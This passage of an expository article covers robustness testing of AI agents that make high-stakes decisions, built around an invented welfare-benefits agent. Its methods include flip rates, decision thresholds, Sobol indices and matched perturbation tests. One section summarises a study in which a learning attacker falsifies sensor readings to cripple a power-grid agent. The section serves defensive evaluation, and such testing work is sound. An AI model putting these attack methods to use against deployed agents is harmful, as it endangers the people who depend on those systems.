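# Robustness testing and assurance evidence for AI agent decisions in high-stakes settings

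## Agents, decisions and what it means for a decision to be robust

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as databases, payment systems and e-mail, as well as through text. Robustness testing means changing, in a controlled way, the circumstances in which an agent decides, to find out whether its decisions stay acceptable. Assurance means turning the results into an argument that an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, can inspect and dispute. Engineers did both long before large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most current agents are built around such a model. Because the model reaches decisions by processing ordinary prose, its behaviour is much harder to predict than that of a fixed list of rules.

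*The AI Agent Index* (2025) reported that no definition of "agent" is widely accepted, and lists properties that agents have to varying degrees, such as acting on the world with little human mediation and planning over many steps. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also treats agency as a matter of degree, and notes that the traditional definition, anything that perceives and acts on its environment, would include a thermostat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools, and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves.

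*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes an agent as invoking other systems and changing their state. This property matters most for testing because an agent's error goes into a record, which the next person or system to make a decision takes as true. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader may or may not believe it.

A decision is high-stakes if its errors are severe, hard to reverse, or made too fast for a person to catch. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a stricter definition that requires severe consequences, either uncertainty or time pressure, and little chance of reversing an error. The looser definition is safer for testing because an error that could be reversed still does damage if nobody reverses it in time.

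In an invented example, a welfare office uses an agent to check each month on people who already receive a benefit. The agent reads the claimant's file, which holds income records, a tenancy agreement, household details and letters, and it can also query a payroll database. It then continues the payment, asks the claimant for documents, or suspends the payment. A suspension takes effect at the next payment run, and no caseworker reviews it first. The claimant's rent is due in one week, but an appeal takes six weeks.

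Some real systems don't go this far. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trialling a machine-learning model that selects benefit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's promise that a member of staff will always make the decision. In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. New Zealand may go further, with a government bill that would allow automated decisions on any benefit matter, according to *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026), a press release in which the opposition Green Party condemns the measure.

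### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the invented office runs its agent on 10,000 old files and finds that it agrees with experienced caseworkers on 98% of them. The other 200 decisions were wrong, and the percentage is the same whether they led to 200 needless letters or left 200 households without rent money. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) account for this difference by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. If a needless letter has a severity of 1 and a wrongful suspension has a severity of 20, an agent that sends needless letters in 2% of cases carries a risk of 0.02, while one that wrongly suspends in 1% of cases carries a risk of 0.20. The second agent carries ten times the risk even though it makes half as many errors. Expected severity is still an average, which can hide rare extremes, and Pan and colleagues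 warn that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

Accuracy also cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random at the same rate, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out. If all 200 errors fall on claimants whose letters went through machine translation, the office can send those files to a caseworker, but it wouldn't know which files to send if the errors could fall on anybody.

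Each old file also exists in only one version. The test may show that the agent was right to suspend a man's payment, but it cannot show whether the agent did so because of his undeclared wages or because of his surname, since nobody ran the same file with a different surname.

### A definition of robustness

The basic robustness test runs the same file again with something altered. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to an agent's inputs or to the environment it works in. Let x be a file together with everything else the agent can look up, and let d be the decision function, so that d(x) is continue, ask or suspend. A perturbation t turns x into an altered version, t(x). Before any test, the office has to sort perturbations into two sets.

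The set I holds the irrelevant changes: another surname, dates in a different format, the payslips filed before the tenancy agreement instead of after it, a letter in other words with the same facts. Invariance means that the decision stays the same when only such details change:

d(t(x)) = d(x) for every t in I

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) say a model must meet essentially this condition to be free of "spurious reliance", which is dependence on features that should not affect its decisions.

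Responsiveness means that the decision changes in the right direction when a relevant detail changes. The set R holds the relevant changes, each with the direction in which it should move the decision. From least to most severe for the claimant, the three decisions are continue, ask and suspend. Verified wages above the income limit should move the decision towards suspension, and proof that those wages belong to another person of the same name should move it back. The tester has to pick files on which the change makes a difference under the rules, because if the agent has already suspended a payment, its decision cannot move any further towards suspension.

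An irregularity in a file may mean that the claimant is getting too little, so not every irregularity is a reason to move towards suspension. Blake notes that the official American measure of payment error includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and that the errors are largely unintentional.

An agent is robust over a set of files E, with respect to stated sets of perturbations I and R, when its decisions on the files in E are acceptable, stay the same under every perturbation in I, and change as specified under every perturbation in R.

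Some simpler definitions require that small changes have small effects, and measure a change by the distance between the original text and the altered one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does this and states that the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. No textual distance would work for the benefits agent. Deleting "not" from "I do not live with my partner" is a tiny edit that may end someone's entitlement, while translating the whole letter into Welsh alters nearly every word but none of the facts.

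### Flip rates, averages and worst cases

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which a perturbation changes the decision. For N files and one irrelevant change t:

FR(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ d(xᵢ) ≠ d(t(xᵢ)) ]

The term in brackets is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree, so 30 flips in 1,000 pairs give a flip rate of 3%.

A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a flip rate of zero is not always the right benchmark. Basu and Chakraborty estimated this noise at about 5%, using 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. But five of the eleven models they tested flipped on fewer than 5% of the meaningful swaps, so 5% can hardly be the noise level for those models. An office would do better to measure the noise of its own agent.

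Flips can also cancel out in the totals. Suppose that rewording the letters for 1,000 claimants makes the invented agent suspend payments to 20 people it would otherwise have kept paying, and keep paying 20 it would otherwise have suspended. The monthly total of suspensions would not change, but the rewording would have changed the decision for 40 people. For this reason, Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, report the flip rate alongside "decision drift", the difference in approval rates between two versions of the same cases. In the invented example, the drift is zero and the flip rate is 4%.

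The flip rate also does not measure the consequences of the flips. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models had nearly the same flip rate, about 19.5%, under the same kind of perturbation. GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.0 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.0, because more of Qwen's flips went from one wrong answer to another. Similarly, for the benefits agent, the formula counts a flip from "continue" to "ask" and a flip from "continue" to "suspend" both as 1, although their consequences differ.

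Robustness can be measured as an average over perturbations or as a worst case. The worst-case figure is the share of files for which at least one change in I flips the decision. Suppose the office tries 20 irrelevant changes on the invented agent and each flips the decision in 2% of the files. The average flip rate is 2%, but the worst-case figure can lie anywhere between 2%, if the same files flip every time, and 40%, if every change flips different files. At 40%, two claimants in five have a file in which some irrelevant change would alter the decision.

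The average suits questions about an ordinary month, when the wording of letters varies naturally. It is the wrong figure when someone, such as a fraudster, can choose the change, and arguably also when the office owes each claimant a decision that does not depend on a date format. Averaging over kinds of task also hides variation. The flip rate of Mistral-7B, another small model in the public-health comparison, ranged from 15% on one dataset to 38% on another.

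### Neighbouring properties

Accuracy is measured on the files as they came in, so the invented agent could match the caseworkers on 98% of them and still suspend a payment because the payslips were in an unusual order. An agent can also be stable without being accurate. If it used last year's income limit, its decisions would stay the same under every irrelevant change and change correctly under most relevant ones, but they would be wrong for everyone whose income lies between the old limit and the new one. The definition includes the word "acceptable" to exclude such an agent.

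Run-to-run consistency means that an agent makes the same decision each time it receives the same input. An inconsistent agent given the same file five times might suspend the payment on three runs and continue it on two. A perfectly consistent agent may still lack robustness. For example, it might suspend Ms Okafor's payment on all five runs and continue Ms Clarke's on all five, even though their circumstances are identical.

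Calibration is the fit between stated confidence and results. If the agent reports 90% confidence in each of a batch of suspensions and 90% of them prove correct, it is calibrated, even if retyping a date would have reversed some of them. A robust agent might report 60% confidence in every decision it gets right, so a caseworker couldn't tell which ones to check.

Generalisation is performance on kinds of cases that the agent has not met. Suppose its developers worked only with the files of employees on monthly pay, and the agent now receives the file of a fisherman who earns income twice a year. This is a new file rather than an altered version of an old one. Usage varies. Larwood and colleagues use "robustness" for how gracefully performance declines near or slightly beyond the edge of a system's design conditions, which is closer to generalisation, and "stability" for the effect of a small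 change in the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls failure on unfamiliar inputs, environments or tasks an out-of-distribution failure.

### Hard cases for the definition

An agent that continues every payment, whatever the file contains, has a flip rate of zero for any change, both on average and in the worst case, and it never contradicts itself between runs. If 95% of the claims in the invented caseload are in order, it is also 95% accurate. Yet it is useless, because it would go on paying a claimant who had died. Testing for responsiveness immediately exposes this defect, which testing for invariance cannot detect. An agent that always asks for documents has the same defect. It looks more respectable, but it also does harm, because it puts people through checks when nothing is wrong. IBTimes UK cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the DWP's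 reviews, according to which only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error.

A test of invariance therefore needs a companion test in which the decision ought to change. Chun and Elkins included one in their experiment. In one of their cases, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the threshold is 680, so the right decision is to deny. Adding a vivid story of hardship should not change that decision, but raising the score to 700 should change it to an approval. Across their scenarios, the models passed this kind of control 82.2% of the time, which Chun and Elkins take as confirmation that the stability they found elsewhere was not mere rigidity. That seems broadly right, though in almost 18% of the controls the models did not respond to the changed evidence as they should have.

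Borderline claims raise a different difficulty, because a small change near a threshold may rightly flip the decision. Suppose the income limit is 1,200 a month. If a claimant's income rises from 1,199 to 1,201, the law requires a flip. But if the income has not changed, and two payroll records differ by 2 only because one of them rounds, a flip means the decision depends on noise. Larwood and colleagues describe the same problem with a light that shows green above 50% and red otherwise, so that small fluctuations around 50% keep switching it. They say hysteresis, which sets the switch-on and switch-off points some distance apart, can remove the problem in a case this simple. The benefits agent could similarly ask for documents whenever the income is within a few units of the limit.

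A flip rate depends heavily on how many borderline files are in the test set. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models with more near-even preferences flipped more often. It also found that some models with few such preferences still flipped a good deal, which it interprets as a sign of flexibility in response to context. It makes sense for the office to report clear and borderline cases separately, because a 3% flip rate might be tolerable among claims within a few units of the limit but would be alarming among claims nowhere near it.

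The hardest case is deciding what belongs in the set I. A claimant's postcode has no bearing on eligibility for the invented benefit, so it would normally count as irrelevant, but it could become evidence of fraud if investigators found a ring registering false claims at addresses in one postcode. It would still be weak evidence about any particular person, and it may also stand in for nationality or disability. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. One defensible answer is that a postcode may change a decision from "continue" to "ask" but never to "suspend". Another is that it may not change the decision at all. We can't use a flip rate to choose between these answers, because someone has to decide what belongs in I before the rate can be calculated.

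Published results also depend on this judgement. Basu and Chakraborty class the source of a credential as irrelevant, and give the example of a model that recommends buying a share when the analysis comes from a top analyst at JP Morgan but holding it when the identical analysis comes from a retail investor's blog. They count this as bias, but many investors would think it reasonable to give weight to the source. Deciding which changes are irrelevant is a legal and moral decision, and the people it affects can contest it only if they can see it. The DWP says that some of its model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system, which is understandable but makes such decisions harder to contest.

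### The operating envelope

Calling an agent robust is uninformative without specifying the changes, files and conditions covered, because every agent is robust when nothing is perturbed and probably none is robust to every perturbation. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which a claim about an agent is made. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs an envelope, a definition of failure and documented evidence, all stated together. Their envelope includes the expected drift in context and any adversarial conditions.

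The invented agent's envelope might cover single adults and couples claiming one named benefit, with files of up to 60 pages in English, the current version of the payroll database, and no more than 5% of records missing. A file in Polish is outside this envelope, and so is a month when the payroll database is down. The office needs a way to recognise such cases and a rule for handling them, presumably by sending them to a caseworker. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator at the edge of the envelope or building in a safety margin around it. They concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and that validating an envelope is an open research question.

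It can be tempting to shrink the envelope until the claim is true. A claim about single adults with one employer and a complete file may be well supported but cover only a tenth of the caseload. Stating the envelope at least lets readers see how narrow the claim is.

The envelope should also include the agent's own configuration. Pan and colleagues require that results be measured on the exact configuration in use, and that the affected parts be retested whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes. If the supplier of the payroll database renames a field, or the developer replaces the underlying model with a better one, last spring's flip rates are for a configuration the office no longer uses.

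Suppose the invented office has done all this, with a stated envelope, a list of relevant and irrelevant changes that it is willing to publish, low flip rates, and an agent that reacts when it should. Three steps still lie between those results and the assurance that a minister would like to give in parliament:

1. From tests to evidence. The office has results on the files and changes it tried, under test conditions, and needs grounds for believing something about live files that it has not tried.
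2. From evidence to an argued claim. A pile of results does not add up by itself. Someone has to build an assurance case, a structured argument that the agent has a stated property in a stated context, and let others attack it.
3. From that claim to ethical conduct. An agent may suspend the right payments across every perturbation in the set and do so for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes a suspension right or wrong. Whether that matters, and whether any test could reveal it, is the most disputed of the three steps.

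## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs and assumptions a decision depends on

The welfare office in the invented example can learn from a flip rate how often a given change alters its agent's decisions, but not which inputs matter most or whether the right decision itself depends on an assumption that reasonable people dispute. Decision analysts investigate both with sensitivity analysis, which means varying inputs and assumptions to find which of them a decision depends on, and how strongly. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is overall. Sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among its sources, so that an analyst knows which inputs are worth measuring better and which hardly matter. A strong dependence on an input that everyone thought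 irrelevant may also point to an error in the model.

Guidance from Oppla, a European knowledge platform on environmental management, lists the usual forms of sensitivity analysis. A one-way analysis varies one assumption and holds the rest fixed. In a threshold analysis, the analyst looks for the value at which the recommendation changes. A multi-way analysis varies several assumptions together, and a probabilistic analysis draws their values at random from stated distributions.

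### The threshold for suspending a payment

Suppose for now that the invented benefits agent can only continue a payment or suspend it. Let p be the probability that the claim is fraudulent, W the cost of wrongly suspending an honest claimant's payment, and F the cost of paying a fraudulent claim. Correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Continuing does harm only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is pF. Suspending is the better choice when pF is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

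p > W / (W + F)

The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If we replace disease with fraud and treatment with suspension, B becomes F, H becomes W, and the two formulas are the same.

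Only the ratio W/F matters. If the office judges a wrongful suspension to be 19 times as costly as paying a fraudulent claim, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. But someone who has seen families evicted might put the ratio at 49, and someone who has to balance the budget might put it at 9. The threshold then lies anywhere between 0.90 and 0.98, with the following results for two claims:

| W/F | Threshold | Claim with p = 0.96 | Claim with p = 0.995 |
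|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | suspend | suspend |
| 19 | 0.95 | suspend | suspend |
| 24 | 0.96 | tie | suspend |
| 49 | 0.98 | continue | suspend |

The recommendation for the first claim flips when W/F passes 24. The recommendation for the second stays the same throughout the range and would not flip until W/F reached 199.

A decision's robustness can depend on a value judgement as well as on facts. More investigation, such as checking payroll records, might change p for the first claim, but it can't settle how bad it is to leave an honest family without rent money. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical formula to represent how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. This works because the patient bears both kinds of harm. In the benefits case, the claimant bears W and the public bears F, so neither has an obvious right to set the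 ratio alone.

A ratio of 19 does not guarantee that the office will let 19 frauds through for every honest claimant it harms. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) makes the same point about criminal trials. Blackstone said that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Convicting only when jurors are at least 91% certain need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though many people take his remark to imply that threshold. Similarly, if the benefits agent uses a threshold of 0.95 and 1,000 claims all have p = 0.995, it wrongly suspends about five and misses no fraud. If they all have p = 0.90, it suspends none and misses about 900 frauds.

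### Varying several assumptions at once

A decision can stay the same in every one-way analysis and still change when two assumptions vary together. For example, suppose the office's best estimates for a claim are p = 0.97 and W/F = 19, with possible ranges of 0.96 to 0.98 for p and 9 to 30 for W/F. If the analyst varies only p, p stays above the threshold of 0.95. If the analyst varies only W/F, the threshold rises to at most 0.968, which is still below 0.97. But if p is 0.96 and W/F is 30, p is below the threshold and the agent should continue the payment.

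A probabilistic analysis also shows how often this happens. If p and W/F vary independently and every value in each range is equally likely, suspending is the better choice in about 94% of the combinations. The analysis doesn't establish whether 94% is enough. Oppla lets the decision-makers determine how much variation is acceptable, and advises people who use AI in such an analysis not to ask the AI whether the results are robust.

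The gaps in a one-way analysis grow quickly with the number of inputs. A file with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 possible combinations, and an analyst who changes one detail at a time from a single starting file sees only 11 of them. Saltelli and colleagues make a similar argument about inputs that vary continuously. Changing one input at a time from the centre of a cube produces points that all lie within a ball inside the cube. In ten dimensions, this ball takes up only 0.25% of the cube's volume, so they conclude that the method leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. Strictly speaking, no finite number of points fills any volume, but they are right that the analyst never visits the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once.

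The starting point wouldn't matter if the effects of the inputs added up, because each input would then have the same effect wherever the analyst started. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and could establish that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. About a third of the papers nevertheless used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Their title describes many published sensitivity analyses as "false", which goes further than this evidence supports, because a flawed method can still identify the right inputs if the interactions between them are weak.

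Interactions arise easily in the benefits example. Suppose the agent suspends a payment only if the payroll database shows undeclared wages (X₁ = 1) and an identity check confirms that they belong to the claimant (X₂ = 1). The decision Y is then X₁ AND X₂. For a clean file, (0, 0), Y = 0. Changing either input alone, to (1, 0) or (0, 1), leaves Y at 0. The analyst would conclude that neither input matters, even though the two together determine every suspension.

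A flip-rate test that changes one detail per file can also miss the effects of details in combination. An agent may ignore a foreign surname or a machine-translated letter alone but change its decision when a file contains both. Factorial experiments, such as one on the chatbot ChatGPT Health, test for such effects by varying several details together.

### Sobol indices

Global sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary together and then works out how much each contributes. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes the indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol' as the currently recommended practice. They divide up the variance of the output, which for the benefits agent could be Y = 1 for a suspension and Y = 0 for anything else. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is:

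Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order sensitivity index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance in the output Y that would disappear, on average, if we knew Xᵢ. To calculate it, we fix Xᵢ at one value and average Y over all the other inputs. We repeat this for each value of Xᵢ, take the variance of the resulting averages, and divide it by the total variance of Y.

The total index also counts the input's interactions with others. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the inputs except Xᵢ, it is:

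Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except Xᵢ. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) counts an input as non-influential if its total index is close to zero. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) notes that the difference between an input's total index and its first-order index measures its interactions with other inputs.

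Suppose X₁ and X₂ in the payroll example are independent and each equals 1 half the time. The agent suspends in a quarter of cases, so Var(Y) = 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average of Y is 0 if X₁ = 0 and 1/2 if X₁ = 1. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index of X₁ is 1/3. By symmetry, X₂ has the same first-order index, so the total index of each input is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The global method therefore shows that the decision depends on both inputs, which the one-at-a-time analysis missed.

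An analyst who reports only first-order indices can still wrongly conclude that an input is irrelevant. Suppose the agent suspends a payment whenever the address on the tenancy agreement differs from the one in the payroll database, and each source independently shows address 0 or address 1 with equal probability. Y is then the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, so Y = 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whichever address the tenancy agreement shows, the chance of suspension is 1/2. The two averages are equal, so their variance is 0 and the first-order index is 0. The same is true of the payroll address. But once one address is known, the other determines the decision, so both total indices are 1.

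The calculation requires running the agent many times. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a widely used design needs N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is the size of the basic sample. With ten inputs and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. The office could reduce the number by treating related inputs, such as all the details of a letter's wording, as one group.

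With a language model, random variation between runs is also part of Var(Y), but no input explains it. If it makes up 10% of the variance, an input that the agent ignores still has a total index of 0.10 under the formula above. The office would have to estimate this share from repeated runs before it could say that a surname mattered. The usual interpretation of the indices also assumes that the inputs are independent, but rent and household size, for instance, are not.

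### An agent without stated utilities

To calculate the threshold, the office had to write down p, W and F. An agent built on a language model has no such numbers for a tester to look up and vary. If asked, it may give a figure for W, but it may not use that figure when it decides, so the tester has to infer its trade-offs from its choices. Those choices can be consistent with many different values. For example, if the agent suspends a payment, it may be acting as if p were 0.96 and W/F were 19, or as if p were 0.85 and W/F were 5.

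One proposal is to measure how closely an agent's choices follow a stated standard and how much the departures matter. Helzner (2026), in *AI Decision Evaluation*, illustrates the second measure with two systems that decide which insurance claims to escalate, both of which violate the standard. One wavers when two options are almost equally good, which does little damage. The other handles ordinary claims well but gives too little weight to unlikely, very costly outcomes, and this failure should worry the insurer much more.

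Helzner's standard is subjective expected utility. For each option, multiply the utility of every possible consequence by the probability the agent assigns to it, and add up the results. The standard requires choosing an option with the highest total. He doesn't argue that this is the only rational way to decide, only that it is a precise standard to measure against. Helzner's *From Decision Quality to SEU Sensitivity* (2026) turns it into a graded measure with the following formula, in which ηᵣ is the expected utility of option r:

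P(choose r) = exp(α·ηᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(α·ηⱼ)

The number α is the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. Utilities run from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best, because α would otherwise depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Helzner gives an example with three options whose expected utilities are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20. Under the formula with α = 20, the agent chooses the first option about 60% of the time, the second about 40%, and the third almost never. If only the first option counted as correct, the agent's accuracy would be only about 60%, but nearly all its errors would lose just 0.02 in expected utility.

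However, a small difference on this scale can still represent substantial harm. For the benefits agent with W/F = 19, a wrongful suspension has utility 0, paying a fraudulent claim has utility 0.947, and a correct decision has utility 1. At p = 0.90, continuing has an expected utility of 0.953 and suspending has one of 0.90. With α = 20, the agent would still suspend the payment about 26% of the time, and one in ten of those claimants would be honest.

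The meaning of α also depends on whose utilities go into the formula. If the tester infers them from the agent's own choices, a high α shows only that the agent is consistent. An agent that gave no weight to wrongful suspensions could score very well. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, accepts that an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with an answer key because its beliefs and values differ from those behind the key. An office that wants to know whether the agent follows office policy would therefore have to set W/F itself and calculate the expected utilities from that.

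Helzner's simulations suggest that inferring the agent's implied W/F from its choices instead would be difficult. They recovered α fairly well, but beliefs and utilities remained poorly determined because a change in one could offset a change in the other. When Helzner replaced half of the 50 choices with gambles whose probabilities were given, so that beliefs no longer affected those choices, the uncertainty about utilities narrowed by less than 1%. For α, the number of choices mattered more than their type, and doubling the number from 25 to 50 reduced the error by 27%.

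Helzner also tried the method on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one problem, described in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026), GPT-4o first assessed four insurance claims separately and then had to forward one for investigation. All three times, it chose a $60,000 theft claim from a business where there was no sign of forced entry and the cameras weren't working, although the claims appeared in a different order each time.

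The experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. More randomness should plausibly make choices less sensitive to expected utility, so this was a reasonable first check on the measure, α. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures, both on insurance claims and on gambles with partly unknown odds. For GPT-4o, α fell as temperature rose in both tasks. For Claude, Helzner detected no clear trend in either. But on the insurance claims, the experiment could reliably detect only effects at least about one and a half times as large as GPT-4o's, so it doesn't show that Claude behaves differently.

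The result is mildly encouraging for the method, since the measure moved in the expected direction for one model. It doesn't justify treating α as a general score for rationality, and Helzner rules out that interpretation. The estimate covers the whole procedure, including the model's written assessments of the claims, and a flexible account of beliefs can mask other departures from the standard. For example, if an agent avoids gambles with unknown odds, the method may record it as pessimistic about them.

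### Disturbing the inputs of a power-grid agent

Engineers can measure how an agent depends on its inputs without attributing any utilities to it. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested an agent that relieves overloaded lines in an electrical grid by switching connections. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). The test, on a simulated grid with 14 nodes, altered only the measurements the agent received, not the grid itself. Any loss of performance therefore came from the agent's reaction to false information.

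They compared three sources of disturbance. The first introduced random errors like those from faulty equipment, such as missing readings. These errors lasted half an hour on average. The second altered every measurement by up to 10% at each step to make the agent's best action look less attractive. The third was itself a learning agent that worked out when and how to interfere.

The metrics included the reward lost, the number of actions changed, how similar the changed actions were to the originals, and how long the grid ran before it failed. On average over 35 simulated episodes, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and running time under most of the random disturbances and under the 10% alterations. Under the learning attacker, it kept less than 30% of both. The attacker changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the heaviest random disturbance and fewer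 than 2 for the 10% alterations.

The damage was therefore far out of proportion to the number of changed actions. It isn't clear how much of the damage was due to the attacker's timing. The attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, so it was less constrained than the method limited to 10%.

To find weak spots, Tjhay and colleagues also calculated how often the agent changed its action when each measurement had been significantly disturbed. Under the 10% alterations, several power lines and the electricity demand at one substation stood out. These results are useful for deciding which sensors to protect, but they don't cleanly estimate each input's influence, because all the measurements changed at once and the calculation didn't separate their effects.

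Some metrics measured recovery. In one episode, the agent's reward declined for about 190 steps and then took about 110 steps to recover. Tjhay and colleagues do not say what values of these metrics would make an agent safe enough to use. They propose setting the thresholds with the people responsible for the decisions.

### Ranges, missing factors and wrong models

The analyst chooses the ranges, and this choice can decide the result. If the benefits office had varied W/F from 9 to 23 instead of 9 to 49, the suspension at p = 0.96 would have looked completely robust. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs when an honest analysis would give an inconveniently wide range of results. They describe a remedy, sensitivity auditing, in which the analyst must check whether anyone has inflated or deflated these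 uncertainties. The office could also publish its ranges, with reasons, before it runs the analysis.

A sensitivity analysis varies only the factors that someone has listed. If the payroll database is always a month out of date and no one has thought of this, every run uses the same old records. The analysis can then attribute all the variation to the listed inputs, even if the old records cause many wrong suspensions.

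A recommendation can also be stable because the model behind it is wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe how this can happen in medicine when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, so that the same event enters both the probabilities and the utilities. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by estimating W as the average harm per suspension in its records. That average already reflects the chance that a claimant is honest, so using it alongside p counts that chance twice. If one past suspension in ten was wrongful and each wrongful one caused harm of 19, the average is 1.9, and with F = 1 the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.66. Varying the estimate by 20% either way gives thresholds between 0.60 and 0.70, so suspending at p = 0.80 would look safe.

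The threshold calculation also left out the agent's third option, asking for documents. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, included the medical equivalent. A doctor can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and so needs two thresholds. Suppose that documents always reveal the truth before the next payment run, and that the work and worry of asking for them count as a loss of 0.2 times F. With W/F = 19, asking is then the best choice for every claim with p between 0.20 and about 0.99, including the one at p = 0.96 that the simpler model would suspend. Even the claim at p = 0.995, which the simpler model would suspend at every W/F from 9 to 49, changes to a request for documents once W/F passes 40. Real documents are slower and less conclusive, which would narrow the range in which asking is best, but varying W/F in the original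 model could not have shown that a better option was missing.

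## Changing one detail of a case: tests on single decisions

The threshold calculation for the invented benefits office varied numbers in a model of the decision. A matched perturbation test varies the case itself: the tester runs it on the agent with and without one change. Each case is its own control, and the tester doesn't need to know how the agent reaches its decisions. The test has four steps:

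1. Write the case. The file must contain everything the agent needs for the decision, such as payslips, rent and household details.
2. Fix the right answer. Caseworkers who have not seen the agent's output apply the rules and record the decision, or the range of decisions, that they would accept. If they did this afterwards, they might talk themselves into agreeing with the agent.
3. Change one factor. The second version of the file is identical except for one detail, and the caseworkers confirm whether the right answer is still the same.
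4. Run both versions in separate sessions, so that nothing carries over from one to the other, and compare the decisions pair by pair.

The third step is difficult because one edit often changes several things. Adding a story of hardship to a loan application, for example, also makes the application longer. Chun and Elkins therefore compared each emotional story with a neutral passage within 10% of its length, such as one about a botanical garden. This meant that length alone could not explain a difference in decisions.

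The fourth step makes the test sensitive. Suppose the invented office runs 1,000 pairs, and machine-translating the claimant's letter changes 40 decisions, 30 from "continue" to "suspend" and 10 the other way. The 960 pairs that agree give no information about the direction of the effect. If translation had no systematic effect, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand such tests. McNemar's test, the usual test for matched pairs with two outcomes, uses this reasoning. If the office had instead used two separate groups of 1,000 claimants and seen suspensions rise from 5% to 7%, the rise would be the same two percentage points, but chance differences between the groups would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

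### Factorial designs

A tester who wants to study several factors can change them in every combination, which is called a factorial design. Four factors with two versions each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions per case. If each condition is run once, all 16 runs help estimate the effect of every factor, because eight include the change and eight do not. If the tester instead divided the 16 runs among a baseline and four single changes, each condition would get only about three.

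A factorial design can also measure interactions, such as one between a foreign surname and a machine-translated letter. Suppose the invented agent suspends the following shares of payments:

| | Original letter | Machine-translated letter |
|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 5% | 6% |
| Foreign surname | 6% | 20% |

A foreign surname adds 1 point when the letter is original and 14 points when it is translated. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 13 points. The surname's average effect, 7.5 points, is far from its effect in either group of claimants. If the cells are equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so the office would need about four times as many runs to estimate the interaction as precisely.

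### The ChatGPT Health triage study

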